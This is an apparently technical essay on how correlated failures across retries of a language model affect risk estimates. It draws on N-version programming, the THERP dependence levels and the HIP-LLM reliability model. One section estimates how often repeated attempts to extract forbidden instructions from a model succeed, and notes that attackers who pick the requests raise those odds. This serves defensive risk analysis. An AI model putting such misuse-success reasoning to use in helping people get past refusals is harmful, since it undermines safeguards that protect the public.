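In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. The counts imply that a second program, chosen at random, failed on about 1.8% of the inputs on which the first failed, 26 times the average failure rate. A second program was still far more useful than a second attempt by one language model. In Bay and Yearick's measurements, a model's second attempt failed at least 45% of the time after a first failure.

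Supporters of N-version programming, including its pioneer Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the students had not followed the method's development rules. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the programs failed independently, and had never claimed that redundant programs bring no benefit. In their data, a majority vote of three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program on average. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been much larger.

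In *Data Diversity* (1988), Knight and Paul Ammann proposed a cheaper method that needs only one program. When a check rejects a result, the system runs the program again on a re-expressed input, meaning different data that should lead to an equivalent result. For instance, a program can compute sin(x) by splitting x into two numbers and combining their sines and cosines. If the program fails only near certain values, the new numbers may avoid them. Ammann and Knight tried this on faulty programs from the missile experiment by moving the radar points slightly. The benefit varied widely between faults, because a small change helps only if it moves the input out of the region where the program fails.

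Rewording a prompt or shuffling multiple-choice options can help when a language model's error depends on the wording or on an option's position, as many of GPT-4.1-mini's answers did in Ding's shuffling test. Some errors persist across a much wider range of prompts, such as those that GPT-4.1 made with every student's prompt in the same study.

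## What dependence level a risk model should assume

A risk model that counts on retries needs a value for the probability that a second attempt fails after the first one has. Analysts of human error have used the same rule for this since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published a handbook on operator mistakes in nuclear power plants. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), starts from the probability q that an action fails on its own. If the preceding action has failed, the probability becomes

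a + (1 − a)q

The weight a is the degree of dependence. At 0, the earlier failure makes no difference, and at 1 it makes another failure certain. THERP has five levels:

| Level of dependence | a | Next action fails (q = 0.1) | Next action fails (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

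Analysts choose a level by judging how closely two actions are related, for example whether an operator performs them in the same place and in quick succession. *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) reports that most methods still use this scale. THERP applied it to the steps within one larger task, but analysts now often apply it between separate events too. A retry at the same question is closer to the original use.

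### Five values without a documented basis

The levels are less precise than they look. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the five values never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park solve the rule for a, so that an experiment can supply the value:

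a = (m/w − q) / (1 − q)

In the formula, w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m is the number in which both actions failed. The formula was applied to student operators who started up a simulated reactor, and its estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%.

These estimates are too rough to replace the old values. No pair had more than two students who failed both actions, and one of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student. Yang and Park also had to take q from another method, because earlier actions might already have affected every action in the experiment. They used 0.001, but the students failed the first action of a pair in 6% to 33% of trials. In the pair with the lowest estimate, the second action failed after 20% of first failures. If the true q for that pair were 0.1, the estimate of a would fall from 20% to 11%.

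The rule does not depend on the five values. Any probability between q and 1 corresponds to some a, so an analyst with data can use the measured value instead of one of the five levels.

### Where language models fall on the scale

For two attempts by one model, the probability that the second fails after the first has failed is ρ + (1 − ρ)q, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. This is the THERP rule with ρ in place of a, so the degree of dependence is exactly ρ. The identity is a derivation from the two formulas, not a finding of Yang and Park or of the language-model studies. It holds when both attempts have the same average failure rate. If the second attempt uses another prompt or model, with failure rate q_B instead of q_A, the rule still works, with

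a = covariance of the two failure rates / (q_A(1 − q_B))

The q for a language model is also easy to measure, because no earlier attempt influences a fresh one. In Liu's GSM8K test of Qwen3-14B, 8.8% of attempts failed, and 74% of retries failed after a first failure. Yang and Park's formula gives an a of 0.71 for these rates, the same as the ρ calculated from split pairs.

Most measured values are at or above THERP's high level. Bay and Yearick found values of 0.41 to 0.61 for Llama-3 models on mathematics problems, which is close to high dependence. The value for the Claude Sonnet agent, with five runs per task, was 0.78. At a temperature of 0.2, all six of Liu's combinations of model and yes-or-no test were between 0.87 and 0.98, so dependence was nearly complete. The lowest value in Liu's study, 0.17 for Llama 3.1-8B at a temperature of 2 on long pairs of questions, is still slightly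 above THERP's moderate level.

It is better to use the measured value of *a* than the nearest dependence level, because many of these values lie in the wide gap between high and complete. If the failure rate is 0.1 and *a* is 0.78, a retry fails about 80% of the time. Rounding *a* down to the high level would give 55%, and rounding it up to complete would give 100%.

The cues a THERP analyst uses to judge dependence do not work for language models. An operator who returns to a gauge the next day may have forgotten yesterday's mistaken idea, but waiting does not make a model's retry more independent. Bay and Yearick found that a problem's success rate hardly changed from one session to another. A day between two calls is therefore no basis for assuming low dependence.

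Boring distinguishes direct dependence, in which one outcome influences the next, from indirect dependence, in which something such as stress affects both actions. Fresh attempts by a model at the same question have only indirect dependence, which comes from the shared question, because the model doesn't see one attempt when making another. The value of a therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the model.

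### Third and later attempts

The THERP rule uses only the preceding action. With q = 0.1 and a = 0.5, it gives 0.55 for the second attempt, and an analyst might simply use 0.55 again for the third:

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.030

Results from pairs of attempts are consistent with any value from 0.030 to 0.053. The lowest value, 0.030, is the most optimistic choice, and it is right only if a second failure reveals nothing new about the question.

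Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, avoided this by letting dependence grow. They studied technicians who service several identical components in turn and may repeat a mistake on each one. In their model, every further failure closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to certainty. Attempt n, after n − 1 failures, then fails with probability

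1 − (1 − q)(1 − a)^(n − 1)

With the same values of q and a, the first three attempts fail with probabilities 0.10, 0.55 and 0.775, each given that the earlier attempts failed, so all three fail with probability 0.043. A language model would produce the same figures if it always failed on about 3.4% of questions, failed half the time on 6%, a quarter of the time on 7%, and so on at lower and lower rates.

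Samanta and Mitra also discuss an older shortcut for cases without data, which takes the geometric mean of the results for independence and complete dependence. They consider it too low when failures are rare. For language models with a ρ of 0.5, it is too low even at a 10% failure rate:

| Calculation | Three attempts all fail | Five attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
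| Geometric mean | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Second attempt's probability used again | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Beta distribution | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Samanta and Mitra's formula | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Highest value that pairs allow | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Complete dependence | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The limits for any number of attempts follow from the populations that give the extreme values. The lowest probability that n attempts all fail is

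q × (ρ + (1 − ρ)q)^(n − 1)

The highest probability falls as n grows, but never below

ρq / (1 − (1 − ρ)q)

This second expression is the largest share of questions on which the model could always fail, given q and ρ. It equals 0.053 in the example. For small q, the probability of three failures is roughly between ρ²q and ρq, which is accurate enough for a first estimate. An analyst with data only on pairs of samples cannot justify a failure probability below about ρq by allowing more retries, because the model may always fail on that share of questions.

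Dependence also affects the choice between a better model and more attempts. Samanta and Mitra compared two components that each fail 0.1% of the time with three that each fail 1% of the time. If failures are independent, both systems fail one time in a million. The pair is safer once a exceeds about 0.03. At a = 0.5, their formula gives a failure probability of 0.05% for the pair and 0.38% for the three. If the same holds for language models, cutting the failure rate of single attempts will usually reduce risk more than adding retries, although a better model may have a different ρ.

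### One input with an uncertain success rate

Zero dependence is correct for repeated attempts at one input when θ, the success rate on that input, is known. A test on a single simulated computer network comes close to this case. Suppose an analyst has an agent try to break into the network ten times, restoring a clean copy before each run, and it succeeds three times. The runs are independent, so the analyst might multiply the estimated failure rate by itself, once for each further run, to predict the chance that those runs all fail.

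Ten runs do not reveal θ exactly, however. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, the results turn the analyst's belief about θ into a beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8. The expected failure rate is 8/12, or 0.67. Five more runs all fail with probability

(8/12) × (9/13) × (10/14) × (11/15) × (12/16) = 0.18

Raising 0.67 to the fifth power gives only 0.13. The difference arises because the agent's true success rate, θ, could be 15% or 55%, and each new failure makes the lower values more plausible. The first failure does not affect the second run, but it should change the analyst's prediction for that run. The calculation is the same as for a question drawn at random from a population, with uncertainty about θ replacing variation between questions.

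This kind of dependence shrinks with testing. If all success rates are considered equally likely before testing, the correlation between future attempts after N test runs is 1/(N + 3). That is 0.08 after ten runs, between THERP's low and moderate levels, and 0.01 after a hundred. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the correct probability that the next five attempts all fail is only about 4% higher than the product of the five individual failure probabilities.

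Even a hundred runs on the same network would measure the agent's success rate θ for that network very well but leave ρ for a population of networks unknown, because ρ depends on how the success rate varies between networks.

### How HIP-LLM treats repeated attempts

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes HIP-LLM, a reliability model that estimates the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. The estimate accounts for uncertainty about the success rate.

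An assessor using HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and then into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Subdomains in one domain share a prior distribution, so test results in Python affect the estimate for C++ but not the estimate for law. The assessor then weights the results by how often each kind of task occurs in real use (the operational profile). The assessor can also specify a range of prior distributions instead of choosing one, and HIP-LLM then reports the highest and lowest results.

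In the simplest case, with one domain and one prior, a model has succeeded on C of N test tasks. The probability that it succeeds on all of the next n is

B(α + C + n, β + N − C) / B(α + C, β + N − C)

where B is the beta function and α and β describe the prior. After 99 successes in 100 tasks, starting from equal belief in all success rates, the chance of another 100 successes is 25%. The expected success rate is 98%, and raising it to the power of 100 gives only 14%. Ignoring the uncertainty therefore understates the chance of a perfect record, just as it understates the chance that every attempt fails.

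HIP-LLM treats tasks as independent draws from the operational profile, each in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next, and say these need a different kind of model. Retries also violate the independence assumption if an analyst enters each attempt as a separate task. Three attempts at each of 100 questions would then count as 300 independent results, but at a ρ of 0.5 they are only as informative about the average success rate as 150 independent results.

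HIP-LLM allows a task to include a whole sequence of prompts, so an assessor can define one task as the complete retry procedure, with up to three attempts and a final answer. Each question then gives one result, so the assessor doesn't need to know ρ. However, the results apply only to the procedure tested. Changing the limit from three attempts to five would require another test or an estimate of how the later attempts depend on the earlier ones.

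### When one success is the hazard

Assuming more dependence is cautious when harm occurs only if every attempt fails, but assuming less is cautious when a single success causes the harm. Suppose people try to obtain forbidden instructions from a model, and an attempt works 10% of the time on average. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a randomly chosen request works.

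| Assumption | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| Independence | 65% |
| Pairs of attempts with ρ = 0.5 | 18–43% |
| Beta distribution with ρ = 0.5 | 26% |
| Complete dependence | 10% |

An analyst who assumed complete dependence as the safe default would report 10%, less than a sixth of the 65% calculated under independence. The 65% figure is exact for one particular request with a known 10% success rate. For an average over different requests, it is an upper limit, by the same proof that Bay and Yearick give for coverage.

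That limit no longer applies if an attacker can choose the request. Suppose a language model always complies with 10% of requests and always refuses the rest. Repeating one random request ten times works 10% of the time, while trying ten different random requests works at least once about 65% of the time. Someone who already knows a request that works needs only one attempt. A risk model of deliberate misuse should therefore use the success rate on the requests attackers would choose, which may be much higher than the average.

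A single system may need different dependence assumptions for different harms. Suppose an agent fails to finish its task on 10% of runs and damages a database on 1% of them, and the system always makes three runs and keeps the best result. The chance that no run finishes the task is highest under complete dependence, at 10%, while the chance that at least one run damages the database is highest under independence, at almost 3%. Without measurements, a cautious analyst would assume complete dependence for the first event and independence for the second. The two assumptions are compatible because each event has its own rates across tasks and its own ρ.

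### Choosing a default

When harm requires every attempt to fail, the case for assuming complete dependence depends on how large the possible errors are. If a model fails on 1% of attempts and its true ρ is 0.5, assuming independence understates the probability of two failures by a factor of about 50, while assuming complete dependence overstates it by a factor of about two. For two attempts, the overstatement is at most a factor of 1/ρ, which is small for most measured values of ρ.

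Assuming complete dependence overstates the failure rate when a system has a sound checker and can make many attempts. In the beta example with a 10% failure rate, ten attempts leave 1.3% of questions unsolved, while complete dependence implies 10%. The assumption also implies the same failure rate for every retry limit, so it cannot help a designer choose between two attempts and ten, or decide when to pass a task to a person.

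Assuming high dependence, with a = 0.5, avoids both problems and is close to the measurements on written mathematics. But those measurements come from older models, and newer models gave values of about 0.8 to 0.95 on short judgments about contracts. Test sets without easy questions can also have a lower ρ than everyday use. For short verdicts, low temperatures and questions with missing information, 0.5 is probably too optimistic.

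A reasonable policy is to use a dependence level of 0.5 for planning, for example to estimate how many tasks will still need a person after a retry, and to show the results for 0.3 and 0.9 beside it. Samanta and Mitra likewise recommend reporting a central estimate with its uncertainty when data on dependent failures are scarce. If a system's safety argument relies on retries, the analyst should assume complete dependence until someone has measured the real value.

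A risk model should assume low or moderate dependence only with evidence for that level. Human reliability analysts can choose these levels because two actions seem only loosely related, but two attempts by one model at the same question are always closely related. An analyst who wants to assume lower dependence because of a changed prompt or a second model should also measure how often both attempts fail on the same questions.

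### Measuring dependence in a particular system

The first step is to define the inputs the system will receive. A random sample from its logs is better than a benchmark because it includes easy and hard tasks in their real proportions. If no logs exist, the analyst can write an operational profile and collect tasks to match it. The test should use the same model version, prompt, sampling settings and tools as the real system, but with answer caching disabled so that each answer is a new sample.

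The next step is to make two fresh attempts at each task and count how many tasks failed twice and how many failed once. These two counts let us estimate q and ρ and bound the probability that three attempts all fail. In Liu's GSM8K test, 32 of 496 problems failed twice and 23 failed once. Three attempts would all fail on between 4.7% and 6.4% of problems, and even the lower bound is about 70 times the 0.07% expected if attempts were independent. The bounds are close together because ρ is high.

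These limits assume that the measured values of q and ρ are exact. Liu allows for sampling error by finding every combination of average success rate and correlation that is plausible given the data, calculating the limits for each, and reporting the widest range. In one test with 6,144 questions, the guaranteed gain from a vote of three was 1.68 percentage points before this correction and 0.70 points after it. The same method gives cautious limits on the probability that every retry fails.

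If the limits are too wide for a decision, the analyst can make a third attempt at the tasks that failed twice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks fail on the first attempt, 60 of these fail again, and 45 of those fail a third time. The estimated probability of three failures is 4.5%, and this estimate requires no assumption about the distribution of θ. The test takes 1,160 attempts in total, because only failed tasks are retried. The analyst should judge success by a more reliable standard than the system's own checker.

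### Why rare failures resist measurement

A tester can measure how often a retry also fails only on tasks where the first attempt failed. If the first attempt fails on one task in 10,000, the tester would need to run about a million tasks to find 100 failures. If a test of 1,000 tasks produces no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the test provides no information about ρ.

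A few failures give little information about the correlation. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of attempts contain four split pairs, in which one attempt fails and the other succeeds, and no double failures. The estimated ρ is slightly negative, and Bay and Yearick's rule would set it to 0. That may be harmless when comparing benchmark scores, but a risk model would then assume independence because of a lack of data. Even if half of all retries after a failed attempt also failed, four pairs with at least one failure would all be split about 20% of the time.

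A small blind spot can account for most of the risk while barely affecting ρ. For example, a model that always fails on one task in 10,000 and fails at random on 1% of attempts at the others would have a ρ of only 0.01, well below THERP's low dependence level. A retry would fail 2% of the time after one failure, half the time after two, and 99% of the time after three. Three attempts would all fail on about one task in 10,000, roughly 100 times the rate if failures were independent. In a test of 10,000 tasks with two attempts each, the blind spot would add about one double failure to the one expected by chance.

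Testers can look for such failures instead of waiting for them. Incident reports and user complaints provide tasks that have already failed once, and testers can write others that the model probably can't solve, such as questions about documents it has never seen. Retrying these tasks shows how often a second attempt helps on each type of failure, but testers still need logs or a cautious guess to estimate how common each type is.

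For the remaining failures, the analyst has only the results of single attempts. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the failure rate of one attempt could still be 0.3%. If harm requires all three of three attempts to fail, the analyst should still use 0.3%, because the test provides no evidence that a retry would succeed.
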